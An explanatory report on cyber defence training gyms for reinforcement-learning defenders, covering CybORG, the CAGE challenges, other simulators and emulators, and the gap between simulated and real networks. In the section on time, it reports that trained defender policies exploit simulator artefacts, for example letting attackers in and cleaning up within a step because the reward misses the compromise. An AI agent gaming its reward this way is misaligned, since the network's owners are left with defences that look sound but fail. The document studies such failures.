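# How closely cyber defence training environments match real enterprise and industrial networks

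## What is a cyber defence gym, and why are defenders trained in one?

A cyber defence gym is a software environment in which a program learns to protect a computer network by trial and error. This program, called the defender or blue agent, observes a network, chooses a response at each step and receives a numerical score for the outcome. A second program, called the attacker or red agent, acts as the intruder and usually follows a fixed script. Some gyms add simulated users, called green agents, which imitate the ordinary work of staff. Training produces a policy, which is a learned rule that maps what the defender observes to what it does. Researchers build gyms because learning this way takes more failures than any organisation could tolerate on a network it depends on. The policy is trained only on the gym's version of a network, so its value elsewhere depends on how accurate that version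 is.

### An intrusion and the cost of stopping it

The ransomware attack on the British Library in October 2023 illustrates the kind of decisions defenders face. The library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) dates the first trace of an outsider on the network to 23:29 on Wednesday 25 October. Three minutes later the intruder was moving around the network. Monitoring software blocked the suspicious activity at 00:21. The IT security manager was alerted at 01:15, extended the block and ran a vulnerability scan, which found nothing. In the morning colleagues checked the activity logs, saw nothing obviously malicious, reset the account's password and later that day unblocked the account. At 01:30 on 28 October, 440GB of data left the library. The attackers also encrypted or destroyed many of its servers.

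The library now believes the first visit was reconnaissance. At the time, the staff had only an alert, a scan that found nothing suspicious, and an account that somebody might have needed for work.

More drastic responses cost more. When criminals broke into the British retailer Co-op's systems in April 2025, the company shut some of them down to contain the attack. According to Co-op's *Half-year Report* (2025), the whole episode reduced revenue by £206 million and operating profit by £80 million in that half-year. At a House of Commons hearing, a questioner compared the shutdown to a doctor cutting off an injured limb to save the body, and suggested that much of the damage may have been self-inflicted. Dominic Kendal-Ward, answering for Co-op, thought it was a good analogy.

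*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) traces a similar intrusion through a test network of eight machines. The attacker exploits a flaw in a WordPress plugin on a public web server, which sets off a single alert much like the others that morning. It then guesses a weak password on an internal time server and rewrites a script that the server runs at intervals with full administrator rights. When the script next runs, the attacker takes control of the server. It finds stored database credentials there, moves to the database server and copies the tables out. Meanwhile, an administrator's routine health check produces a port scan indistinguishable from the attacker's reconnaissance, and a backup job opens a remote session on the time server while the attacker's session is still running.

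Every five seconds, the defender in this network chooses among five kinds of action. It can isolate a host, which cuts off both the attacker and the host's users. It can reboot a host, which clears whatever the attacker holds in memory and ends everyone's sessions. It can plant a decoy, which a cautious intruder may recognise. It can increase logging on a host without disrupting users. It can also wait, which leaves the database open. Isolating or rebooting a host disrupts its users just as much if the host was never compromised.

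That disruption can outweigh the harm it prevents. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) gave defenders two commands on a 37-machine test network, one to power a host off and one to block its traffic to and from other subnets. Each command added to the defender's penalty for as long as it stayed active. Against an automated attacker that kept to the fastest path towards one payroll server, a defender that did nothing for two hours scored better on average than any of the trained or rule-based defenders. The scoring penalised lost availability heavily, and this attacker compromised few valuable machines, so a defender had to be precise to do better than no defender.

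### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy without anyone labelling the right answers. In one turn of the loop on the eight-machine network, the alert count on the web server might rise by one. That count and a few readings from every other host form the observation. The defender picks an action, such as isolating the server. The attacker makes its next move, the server's users lose their connections, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives some typical reward values, including −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for not intervening. The defender never learns directly whether isolating the server was wise. It plays many episodes, each a run from a known starting state to an end point, and the training algorithm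 adjusts the policy towards behaviour that collects more reward.

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). For a network, the symbols mean:

- S is the set of states. A state describes the whole network at one moment: which hosts the attacker controls and with what privileges, which services are up, what the users are doing.
- A is the set of actions open to the defender, such as isolating host 3 or waiting.
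- P gives the transition probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the network moves to state s′ if the defender takes action a in state s. The attacker and the users are part of P, because the environment is everything except the defender.
- R is the set of rewards the defender can receive, such as −2, −1 and +0.1.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

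"Markov" refers to an assumption: the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the network got there. The defender's aim is to maximise the expected value of the discounted return,

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

where rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t.

With the sample rewards, the best action can depend on γ. Suppose one host looks suspicious, five steps remain, restoring the host cleans it at once, and the attacker does not come back. With γ = 0.9, restoring it now and then leaving it alone returns about −0.69. Waiting for all five steps returns +0.41 if the host was healthy and −7.78 if it was compromised. Restoring therefore has the higher expected return once the chance of compromise exceeds roughly 13%. With γ = 0.5, later harm weighs less, and the threshold rises to about 28%. A defender who puts the chance of compromise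 at 20% should therefore restore the host when γ = 0.9 but leave it alone when γ = 0.5, even though the network and the attacker are the same.

Real defenders don't see the state, though. The partially observable version of the model adds Ω, the set of possible observations, and O(o | s, a), the probability of observing o given the state and the action. On a network, O accounts for missed attacks and false alerts (alerts that harmless activity causes). Du and Kiekintveld's defender sees alert counts, whether each host is up, and whether a decoy is active or has fired. It has to infer whether a host is compromised, and a single observation is seldom enough to tell. An alert on the web server and a login on the time server five minutes later mean more together than apart, so the defender's policy keeps a running summary of past observations. The library's security manager faced the same problem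 with a blocked account and an empty scan.

### Where a defender can practise

A policy at the start of training acts more or less at random. On a production network, one that an organisation needs for its daily work, it would cut off healthy servers before it learned not to. Somebody would also have to launch real attacks on the network repeatedly, and *Beyond CAGE* (2022), a study of learned network defenders, warns that live attacks for training can significantly affect operations. Training would also take too long. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) estimates that current algorithms need thousands to millions of rounds, each starting from a known state and ending with a reset, and a working network cannot be reset that often.

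The usual substitute is a simulation, a model of the network in code, with no real operating systems or traffic. A compromised host may be just a changed value in memory, so a simulator runs steps very quickly on modest hardware. Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, measured the difference for attacking agents, not defenders. Training on a network of virtual machines took between 7 and 20 days. In a simulator of the same task, three algorithms took an average of about 6, 17 and 26 minutes to learn the best policy. However, the researchers had generated the simulator from data recorded on the virtual machines. Ten days of random play did not yield enough data, and collecting enough initially took about as long as training on the virtual machines would have.

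Those virtual machines form an emulation, a copy of a network that runs real software on virtual machines or containers. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) points out that an emulation needs more computing power as the network grows and its applications become more complex. Actions also take as long as they would on a real network. In *CyGIL* (2021), which describes an earlier version of the emulator that Li and colleagues used, an episode lasted about 30 seconds in a simple attack game and 20 to 30 minutes in a harder one. At 20 minutes each, a million episodes on one copy of the network would take 38 years. The slowness has some value, because an agent on a real network also has to cope with variable delays.

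Training in an emulation is possible if the algorithm needs few enough episodes. Du and Kiekintveld trained their defender for three days on eight parallel copies of the eight-machine network. Each episode took about eight minutes, and restoring the machines afterwards took 35 to 90 seconds, so they could run at most about four thousand episodes. The defender could learn from so few because it practised mostly inside a model of the network that it had learned during training. Scripts played the users and attackers on the test network, which the researchers call "operational", and they say they have not tried the policy on a production network.

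A cyber range is a large emulated network built for exercises and tests. Nyberg and colleagues used Crate, which belongs to the Swedish Defence Research Agency and has hosted national and international exercises since 2008. Operators can return the whole network to a saved snapshot. In the experiment, simulated staff exchanged emails, opened files and used remote desktops while an automated attacker worked its way into the network. This is about as close to a real office under attack as a defender can get without endangering anyone's work, but training on the range is slow. The defender received new events every 30 seconds and needed two million training steps, which would have taken nearly two years on the range, even without restoring the network between episodes. The researchers therefore trained the defender in a simulator and used the range for testing.

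Training defenders on a production network, with real staff and real intruders, is slow and risky. Most therefore learn in simulators, the fastest and least realistic of the available settings, for reasons that have little to do with how well a simulator represents a network.

### Two gaps between the gym and the network

Fidelity is how closely an environment matches the network it represents, in the respects that affect the agent's decisions. Where the match is poor, a policy may do worse on the real network than expected from its training. Researchers call the difference between the two environments the sim-to-real gap. Hicks and colleagues divide this gap into two parts in their report on a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. The division is a considered judgement by people who build these environments, and it does not measure how much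 each part contributes.

The virtualisation gap is the part due to unrealistic machines and unrealistic people. On the machine side, a simulator might complete every defensive action in one step, whereas on Du and Kiekintveld's network a reboot took two to six seconds, depending on load, and isolation took less than one. A policy that relies on the uniform timing has learned a simulator artefact, a feature of the code with no counterpart in the real system. On the human side, a gym without simulated users never penalises a defender for actions that would cut off real users. User activity also makes the evidence of an attack less reliable. Nyberg and colleagues found that, with no attacker present, the average chance of a false alert, per time step and per type of attack event, rose from 1.7% to 3.3% when simulated staff were active.

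The modelling gap comes from turning the defence of a network into a reinforcement learning task. Hicks and colleagues break it into four components.

Sequence modelling concerns the timing of actions. Many gyms have the attacker and defender take turns, but *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) notes that real adversaries do not. In the British Library attack, for example, the intruder acted before the security manager had finished the scan.

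Observation modelling determines what the defender sees. Participants in the workshop complained about "magic" observations, such as an entry that directly shows whether a host is compromised. A simulator can supply this entry because it stores the true state of each host, whereas the library's staff had to rely on logs.

In action modelling, designers reduce an operator's commands to a short menu. A defender that can only isolate, restore or wait cannot extend a block, reset a password or release an account, as the library's staff did.

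Reward modelling turns the organisation's aims into numbers. If the penalty for restoring any host is −1, the defender will treat an office workstation and a server that the whole business relies on as equally important.

Better virtual machines alone cannot close this second gap. Hicks and colleagues observe that an agent trained on a real production network, among real users and attackers, would face no virtualisation gap. Someone would still have to decide how long a time step lasts, which logs go into the observation, what the defender may do and how heavily to penalise an hour of lost service. Du and Kiekintveld's network runs real web, database and login services, but its defender chooses one of five actions every five seconds, for a reward that the two researchers defined. The two gaps interact, since a designer cannot build a realistic observation from logs that the simulator never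 produces. But even on a perfect copy of the British Library's servers, a reward that penalised a blocked account too heavily would train a defender to unblock it.

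## Which gyms are in use, and how do they represent a network?

Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2023) report in *Canaries and Whistles* that researchers had described at least 16 simulation environments for autonomous cyber defence by 2023. The best known is the Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG), which Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group built and which underlies a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) call these challenges the most used of the simulators on which researchers compare learned defenders. More often than not, therefore, CybORG's designers have decided how a network is represented to a trained defender.

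### CybORG: every action written twice

Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021) designed *CybORG* so that an agent could train in a simulator and then act on real operating systems without changes to its code. The simulator is a finite state machine, meaning that it is always in one definite state and actions move it to another. The state records every system and connection in the scenario: which processes run on each host, who owns them, which accounts and files exist, and which machines have a connection open.

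Each action has preconditions, which the current state must meet for the action to succeed, and effects, which are the changes a successful action makes to the state. For example, CybORG's first test scenario contains a Linux gateway that accepts remote logins over SSH with the username "pi" and the password "raspberry". When an attacker tries to guess the password, the simulator checks its record of the network. If the gateway is reachable, its SSH port is open and the password is weak, the simulator adds a session for the attacker without sending any packets or trying any passwords.

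The designers recorded details as small as the creation of a single file. With a less detailed state, an action might succeed in the simulator but fail on a real machine.

The second definition of each action is a command for the emulator. There, the same password attack runs Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing break-ins, against a live virtual machine. CybORG can also issue commands through Velociraptor, a tool that investigates hosts for signs of compromise. The emulator filters the tools' output and merges it into an observation of the same form as the simulator's. Somebody has to write both definitions by hand, and the two may not match, as the designers found when they moved trained attackers between the simulator and the emulator.

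CybORG describes each scenario in a text file that lists the subnets, the hosts and the connections between them, the agents, the actions open to each side, what each agent knows at the start and how the reward works. Further files describe the available types of host, including their patches, services, user accounts and password hashes. Each host type also has the identifier of a disk image, which is used only in emulation. To emulate a network, CybORG reads the same scenario file, creates the subnets and routing in Amazon's cloud, and starts a virtual machine from the right image for each host. It can run several copies of a scenario in parallel. Standen and colleagues deliberately kept the files short, so default behaviour fills in much of what a scenario file omits.

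After each action, the agent receives an observation, a dictionary of labelled entries. One entry records whether the last action succeeded, failed or had an unknown result. The rest are grouped by host and cover each host's network interfaces, sessions, users, operating system and processes. The agent gets only the data that its tools could plausibly have collected.

A neural network cannot take a dictionary of changing length as input, so code called a wrapper converts the dictionary into a fixed-length list of numbers. A policy can distinguish two situations only if the wrapper gives them different numbers, however detailed the underlying state is. In the second CAGE challenge, the standard wrapper represents each host with four binary digits.

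### CAGE 1 and 2: a factory's office network

The Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE) is a working group of The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), through which Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share defence research. For each challenge, the group publishes a network and its scripted attackers, and teams submit defenders. CAGE 1 ran from August 2021 to February 2022, and CAGE 2 from April to July 2022. TTCP lists Mindrake as the winner of the first and CardiffUni as the winner of the second.

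Both challenges use the same network layout, according to *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023), but the organisers greatly expanded the defender's set of actions for CAGE 2. They describe the result in detail in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023).

The network supports a factory and has 13 hosts in three subnets. The first subnet has five user machines. The second has three enterprise servers and the machine the defender works from. The third has three operational hosts and the operational server, which the factory cannot operate without. The attacker starts every episode with administrator rights on one user machine, User 0, and the defender can never remove the attacker from that machine.

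Two scripts play an active attacker. B-line has the network map from the start and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander has no map, so it tries to take over every host in a subnet before moving to the next. A third script, Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether a defender can leave a healthy network alone. A simulated user's activity also causes false alerts for the defender, according to *Beyond CAGE*.

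The defender picks one of 145 actions at each step. Two of them, Sleep and Monitor, need no target. The other 143 come from 11 kinds of action, each of which can be applied to any of the 13 hosts. Analyse examines a host closely. Remove ejects an attacker who has ordinary user rights but not one who has administrator rights, while Restore ejects either. The remaining eight kinds each plant a different decoy, a fake service such as a web or mail server that wastes the attacker's time.

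At every step the reward is

R = −0.1(H − 1) − S − B − 10I

where H is the number of user and operational hosts on which the attacker has administrator rights, S is the number of servers on which it has them, B is 1 if the defender used Restore, and I is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. Subtracting 1 from H leaves out User 0, which the defender cannot help. The highest possible total is 0.

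The organisers ran each defender against each script in episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps, with 1,000 episodes per combination. The best of the 18 entries averaged between −11.8 and −11.0 against B-line over 100 steps. A defender loses about that many points in a single step in which the attacker disrupts the operational server, so these defenders almost always kept B-line away from its target. The strongest group overall used a hierarchical design, in which one component identified the attacker and handed control to a policy trained against it. This approach is effective in a competition with two active scripts to recognise.

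*CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) later introduced a corrected version of CAGE 2 and a simplified rewrite called MiniCAGE. MiniCAGE keeps the rules but leaves out the underlying files and processes. It ran about 950 times faster than the original when 100 copies ran in parallel on one processor, and it can also be used to train attackers.

### One turn of CAGE 2

Suppose B-line is attacking and has administrator rights on User 0 and User 1. One step ago it broke into the server Enterprise 1, where it has only ordinary rights so far. Its route leads from there to Enterprise 2 and then to the operational server. The defender does not see this state.

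What the defender sees is a list of 52 numbers, four for each host. Ecosyste.ms' *cyborg_plus_plus* page carries a developer guide from the Alan Turing Institute that explains how to read them:

- 0, 0, 0, 0: no activity detected on the host
- 1, 0, 0, 0: a scan detected
- 1, 0, 1, 1: a break-in detected on the previous turn
- 0, 0, 1, 1: a break-in detected on an earlier turn
- 0, 0, 1, 0: the defender has used Remove on the host, successfully or not

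Enterprise 1 therefore probably shows 1, 0, 1, 1 and User 1 shows 0, 0, 1, 1. Most kinds of break-in have a 95% chance of appearing in the observation, so about one time in twenty the list would give no sign of what happened on Enterprise 1. None of the five codes distinguishes ordinary rights from administrator rights.

Both sides now choose at the same time, without seeing the other's choice. B-line tries to become administrator on Enterprise 1. The defender might reasonably choose Remove, since the break-in happened only one step ago and Remove carries no penalty. According to the guide, though, the attacker's action takes priority when these two conflict, so B-line succeeds and Remove has no effect. If the defender chooses Restore instead, the defender's action takes priority and B-line loses the server.

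The reward for this step does not separate the two choices. After Restore, the attacker is administrator on two user machines and no servers, so

R = −0.1(2 − 1) − 0 − 1 − 0 = −1.1.

After Remove, it also has one server, but the defender has paid nothing for Restore:

R = −0.1(2 − 1) − 1 − 0 − 0 = −1.1.

The difference appears from the next step onwards. After Restore, the defender loses 0.1 points per step while it waits, and B-line has to break into Enterprise 1 again. After Remove, the defender loses 1.1 points per step for as long as B-line keeps the server, and B-line can already start attacking Enterprise 2. If B-line disrupts the operational server, the loss is 10 points per step until the defender restores that machine. The training algorithm can learn that Restore was better only from those later rewards.

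Placing a decoy on Enterprise 1 a few steps earlier might have avoided the choice. This takes one step, and the attacker usually needs at least two to discover that the decoy is fake. In Kiely and colleagues' analysis, the three leading entries scored about the same. Two relied mainly on decoys, while the third mostly analysed hosts and removed the attacker before it could gain administrator rights.

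### CAGE 3 and 4: many defenders at once

The third challenge, from September 2022 to February 2023, simulated a swarm of 18 drones instead of an office network. The drones fly in a square of 100 by 100 units and relay messages for people on the ground. Each can reach others within 30 units, so the network's connections change constantly. All of the drones left the factory with dormant malware in their firmware. Hicks, Mavroudis and their co-authors entered this challenge, and *Canaries and Whistles* describes its rules.

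At each step, there is a 5% chance that malware activates on a random drone and removes its defender. The malware then follows one of six behaviours, such as spreading to neighbours, flooding a drone with traffic or silently intercepting messages, and sometimes switches between them. Each drone still under friendly control has its own defender, which can choose from 56 actions. A defender can clear low-level intruders from its own drone, block or unblock traffic from any drone, or try to retake a lost drone, which works 75% of the time and uses bandwidth. Nearby defenders can also exchange 16-bit messages.

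A simulated user on each of the 18 drones sends one message per step to a random recipient, and the team loses a point whenever a message fails or the malware reads it. The worst possible score over 500 steps is −18 × 500 = −9,000. Even a perfect defence loses some points, because the drones sometimes drift apart and leave some messages without a route. TTCP does not name a winner on its list of challenges. In the preliminary results of July 2023, Hicks and colleagues' Canary, a set of hand-written rules, ranked first among 12 approaches from eight teams.

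CAGE 4 returned to an enterprise network in 2024. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* describes a military base that coordinates drone patrols. Its network has a headquarters with three security zones, two deployed networks with two zones each, and a contractor's network with one. For each episode, the gym randomly picks one to six servers and three to ten user hosts for every zone, giving 32 to 128 machines in total. One defender covers the headquarters and four others cover one deployed zone each. Nobody defends the contractor's network, where the attacker always keeps a foothold.

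Several features make a defender's decisions in CAGE 4 more like those of real staff. Blocking traffic between zones takes one time step, analysing a host takes two, removing malicious processes takes three and restoring a machine takes five. A defender cannot cancel an action once it has begun. Every host has a simulated user who works locally or connects to a service, with a 1% chance of raising a false alert each time. Users also open phishing emails, which can let a new attacker into a zone.

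Most of the penalties depend on those users. The defenders lose points when a user cannot work or cannot reach a service, when a user connects to a compromised service, and when the attacker carries out its disruptive action. The amounts vary with the phase of the mission. The defenders normally lose 1 point for failed local work in Operational Zone A, but 10 while that zone's mission is under way. A restore takes the machine away from its user for five steps, so a restore there during the mission could lose them up to 50 points, whereas the penalty for Restore in CAGE 2 is always 1. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator also deducts a point for each Restore, which the published reward tables leave out.

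A defender responsible for one zone receives 92 numbers per step. One gives the mission phase. Another 27 identify the zone and show which connections are blocked and which should be blocked under the policy. The next 32 contain two flags for each of up to 16 hosts, one for a suspicious process and one for a suspicious connection. The last 32 contain an 8-bit message from each of the other four defenders. The headquarters defender receives 210 numbers because it watches three zones.

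Each attacker chooses its actions at random, using a table of probabilities that depend on what it has achieved so far on a given host. Rice and colleagues reproduce the table. On a host that it has scanned, in a subnet it has not yet explored, the attacker has a 50% chance of trying to break in, a 25% chance of looking for more hosts and a 25% chance of checking for a decoy. Once it has administrator rights and has explored the subnet, it is equally likely to disrupt operations or degrade the users' service.

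TTCP ranks CAGE 4 entries by their average score over 100 episodes of 500 steps. To help entrants check their software, TTCP (2024) gives the result of a run with placeholder agents, which averaged −18,386 points. KEEP, a graph-based defender, has a leaderboard score of −193.68. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) describes KEEP as the highest-scoring policy on CAGE 4 that did not use hand-written rules.

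### Other ways to model a network

Several well-known gyms train attackers but have no learning defender. CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft released in 2021, represents a network as a graph whose nodes have services, firewall rules and vulnerabilities. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) lists three moves for CyberBattleSim's attacker: exploit a vulnerability on a machine it already holds, exploit one on another machine, or connect with stolen credentials. A successful move might reveal a password or another host. The original version can include a fixed, scripted defender but has no interface for training one. *Towards the Deployment of Realistic Autonomous Cyber Network Defence*, a review by Vyas, Mavroudis and Burnap (2025), reports that other researchers have since added decoys and a learning defender.

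The Network Attack Simulator (NASim) reduces a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a network, to seven kinds of move: four scans, an exploit, an escalation of privileges and doing nothing. Its successor, *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023), adds an emulator that shares the simulator's interface. Each of the attacker's actions matches a Metasploit module that can run against virtual machines. A NASimEmu scenario represents a type of organisation, such as a typical university. Its topology, operating systems and services stay fixed, while the number of hosts and their configuration change between episodes, so an attacker cannot rely on memorising one network.

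NetSecGame is difficult largely because an attacker must discover networks, then services, then data before it can steal anything. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) compared it with other gyms as a setting for attacker agents and found its task harder than Cyberwheel's, because discovery comes first and there are more actions to choose from. CyberBattleSim gives an attacker more of that information but mixes it with many numbers that are irrelevant to the next move.

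Yawning Titan, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is the most abstract of the gyms for defenders. It represents a network as a graph whose nodes are little more than safe or compromised. Vyas and colleagues point out that neither side's actions correspond to what a real defender or intruder would do. They take its purpose to be testing algorithms efficiently. It suits that purpose because a researcher can generate graphs of any size and quickly find out whether a method copes when the network grows. King and colleagues used it this way, as the simplest of three tests, with CAGE 2 and CAGE 4 as the others.

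PrimAITE, from the defence company QinetiQ, is a simulator for training defenders. It models connections, IP addresses, ports, operating systems and services, much as CybORG does, and lets users build their own networks.

Researchers at the American non-profit MITRE developed FARLAND, which uses programs to generate families of networks instead of relying on a fixed one. Training can begin with easy networks and move to harder ones. *Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021) argues that chess has one board and one set of rules, whereas a defender's network, opponents and goals keep changing. A policy's success on one network may therefore be weak evidence of how it will do on another. FARLAND's attackers can drift away from the techniques in MITRE's public catalogue of known attack methods. They can also target the defender's learning, as *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*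 explains, for example by feeding the policy misleading observations. Standen and colleagues saw FARLAND as a complement to CybORG, because FARLAND deals mainly with network traffic and CybORG mainly with activity on hosts.

*Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (2024) presents Cyberwheel, a gym from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, designed so that researchers can redefine the network, reward, observations and actions without rebuilding the rest. In the paper's first example, a defender learned in simulation to place decoys. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), the same configuration can also describe an emulated network, where the defender's observations come from detectors that read the machines' logs. These detectors can miss intrusions, so the defender does not have perfect information.

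*The MAL Simulator* represents a network as an attack graph instead of a conventional map of hosts. Software generates the graph from a model of the network and a description, written in the Meta Attack Language (MAL), of how attacks on that type of system can unfold. The nodes are defences and steps an attacker could complete, such as "log in to the database server". Arrows show which steps make others possible. Some steps require only one earlier step, while others require several to be completed. Switching on a defence blocks some attack paths. The state consists of the steps the attacker has completed and the defences that are active. The quality of the simulation depends on whether the graph contains the paths a real intruder would take.

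### What runs underneath an emulated network

An emulator needs a platform that can create machines, connect them and return them to a clean state. Some platforms, such as GNS3, a free program popular with network engineers, specialise in the connections. GNS3 runs real router and switch software alongside virtual machines, so it suits experiments where routing matters.

Standen and colleagues list three older research environments, VINE, SmallWorld and BRAWL, that copy enterprise networks using cloud and virtualisation systems like OpenStack. OpenStack is open-source software for running a private cloud, and it can start many virtual machines across a pool of servers. All three environments can imitate users, and BRAWL can also run CALDERA, an automated attacker from MITRE. FIREWHEEL, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, builds a virtual network from a description of the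 experiment that researchers write in code, so other people can repeat the experiment exactly.

Platforms also differ in how quickly they can reset a network. DETERlab, an older shared testbed, depends on its own physical machines and is slow to reconfigure. Galaxy restores saved snapshots quickly but runs only one virtual machine on each physical computer. CybORG uses rented cloud machines, partly to avoid such limits.

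Docker is a lighter alternative to virtual machines. It runs programs in containers, which share the core of one operating system, whereas each virtual machine needs its own. A computer can run many more containers than virtual machines, and containers start faster. But a container on a Linux machine cannot stand in for a Windows desktop, where many office intrusions begin.

Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, built a gym of this type at the defence company Thales. They used Kathará, a tool that assembles Docker containers into networks with working routers and firewalls. Their example network represents a small company with five staff machines, two machines that an intruder already controls, and an inner subnet with web, file and name servers. Scripted users browse websites and open shared files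 at irregular intervals. The attacker breaks into a web server, gathers password hashes, passes them back to its foothold, sends them out of the network and deletes its traces.

Real software also does things that nobody planned for the exercise. In one of the Thales datasets, browsers tried to send usage data to an outside service, but the internal name server could not resolve the address. The repeated queries made up roughly 216,000 of the 238,000 recorded flows. A simulator would contain that traffic only if someone had programmed it. So far, Hürten and colleagues have used the gym to train and test a classifier that detects attacks. The gym also has an interface through which a defender could act, but they have not yet trained a defender.

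### The gyms side by side

Few of these projects have a stated maintenance status, so the last column of the table gives the most recent dated release, competition or research use. Research use shows that the code still runs, but not that anyone is maintaining it.

| Gym | Simulation or emulation | Side that can learn | Simulated users | Network size | Latest dated activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
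| CAGE 1 and 2 (CybORG) | Simulation; the CAGE 2 emulator is not public | Defender; both in MiniCAGE | Yes | 13 hosts | Corrected version, 2024 |
| CAGE 3 (CybORG) | Simulation | Defenders | One per drone | 18 drones | Challenge closed February 2023 |
| CAGE 4 (CybORG) | Simulation | Defenders | One per host | 32 to 128 hosts | Challenge closed May 2024; Rice and colleagues' audit, November 2026 |
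| CyberBattleSim | Simulation | Attacker; defender in extensions | No | Configurable | Used by Saika and colleagues, October 2026 |
| NASim and NASimEmu | Simulation; NASimEmu adds emulation | Attacker | No | Configurable | NASim used by Saika and colleagues, October 2026 |
| NetSecGame | Simulation | Both | Optional | Set by scenario | Used by Saika and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Yawning Titan | Simulation | Defender | No | Any graph | Used by King and colleagues, September 2025 |
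| PrimAITE | Simulation | Defender | Yes | Configurable | Reviewed by Vyas and colleagues, January 2025 |
| FARLAND | Both | Defender | Set by scenario | Varies by design | Described in 2021; closed source |
| Cyberwheel | Both | Both | None described | Configurable | Used by Saika and colleagues, October 2026 |
| MAL Simulator | Simulation | Both | None described | Set by the attack graph | Paper, September 2026 |
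| Thales gym | Emulation (Docker) | Defender planned | Yes | Seven workstations plus servers | Paper, October 2026 |

Fewer gyms let users train a defender in a simulator and then try it on real software. CybORG was designed for this, but Vyas and colleagues report that the emulator for CAGE 2 is closed source, so outside teams can train defenders on the challenge but cannot test them on its virtual machines. FARLAND is also closed. Cyberwheel offers both simulation and emulation, as does the Cyber Security Learning Environment (CSLE), an open-source platform from Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology that trains defenders in simulation and evaluates them on an emulated system. Most of the other defenders in the table have run only on a simulated network defined by their gym's programmers.

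## What do the gyms leave out of a working enterprise network?

Simulators are fast because their designers leave out most of the network. An omission does harm when it lets an agent earn reward for a habit that would fail on a working network. Researchers have measured only a few of these habits, and the rest are inferred from how the gyms work.

### Time

*Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the standard convention in reinforcement learning, in which the environment (here, the network) pauses while the agent (the defender) chooses an action, and the agent pauses until the next observation arrives. On a working network, the intruder and the staff keep acting while the defender decides.

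Events within a time step can also go unrecorded. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) shows that an attacker in Yawning Titan can take a node and lose it again before the step ends, so that neither the observation nor the reward records the compromise. A policy can learn to let the attacker in and clean up afterwards, because this scores as well as keeping the attacker out. On a real server, an attacker may need only a few seconds to copy a password that works elsewhere.

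In the same study, the researchers tested the effect of turn order by training defenders in games where the attacker always moved first, the defender always moved first, or the order varied and sometimes gave the attacker two moves in a row. They tested each defender under the order it had trained with and counted compromised nodes at the worst moment of each step. With a reward of −1 per compromised node, the average was 4.13 nodes when the attacker moved first, 2.98 when the defender moved first and 11.75 when the order varied.

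Much of that damage occurred because the defenders failed to learn a good defence. On a 50-node network, defenders trained with a simpler reward averaged 0.90 compromised nodes when the attacker moved first and 18.04 when the order varied. The best of the 25 training runs with varying order reached 0.94, so training could produce a nearly perfect defence but did not do so reliably.

The gyms also leave out delays. According to *CSLE* (2026), which describes the KTH platform, an attack or a defensive reconfiguration can take several minutes on the emulated network but milliseconds in the simulator. A simulator can still represent the wait by giving each action a duration, as CAGE 4 does. *NetForge RL* (2026) presents a gym that also delays the evidence. It logs an action only when the action finishes, so the defender cannot see a break-in under way and has to react to the scanning that came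 before it. A policy trained on instant results can learn to assume that the next observation shows whether its last action worked. If alerts continue because a restore is still running, the policy may order another one.

The gyms also limit the length of an episode, to at most 100 steps in CAGE 2. Hicks and colleagues note that some real intruders hold their access for months or years before using it. The reward gives a policy no incentive to incur the penalty for removing an intruder who would do damage only after the final step.

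### Evidence

Some gyms give the defender certain knowledge of a compromise. Yawning Titan's observation includes the compromise status of every node. CAGE 2 hides more, but its Analyse action reveals a compromised host "with 100% certainty", according to the developer guide on Ecosyste.ms. In CAGE 4, contact with a decoy proves that an attacker is present, because TTCP programmed the simulated users never to touch one. A policy can therefore learn to check once and trust the result. Such checks are less reliable on a real network, where an inventory scan might touch a decoy. The British Library's scan after its first alert found nothing.

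Real networks also lose some of the evidence that defenders rely on. Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues report in *Lessons Learned from 10k Experiments to Compare Virtual and Physical Testbeds* that their tool for recording system calls (requests from programs to the operating system) dropped events when many containers were running. A defender trained only on complete logs may take an absence of recorded events as a sign of safety.

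Errors in a gym's code can distort the evidence in ways that no real network would. Emerson and colleagues found that the original CAGE 2 detected break-ins on certain hosts far less often than on others, and that only some types of break-in reliably triggered the penalty. A policy trained on that version could learn to neglect particular machines because of these errors.

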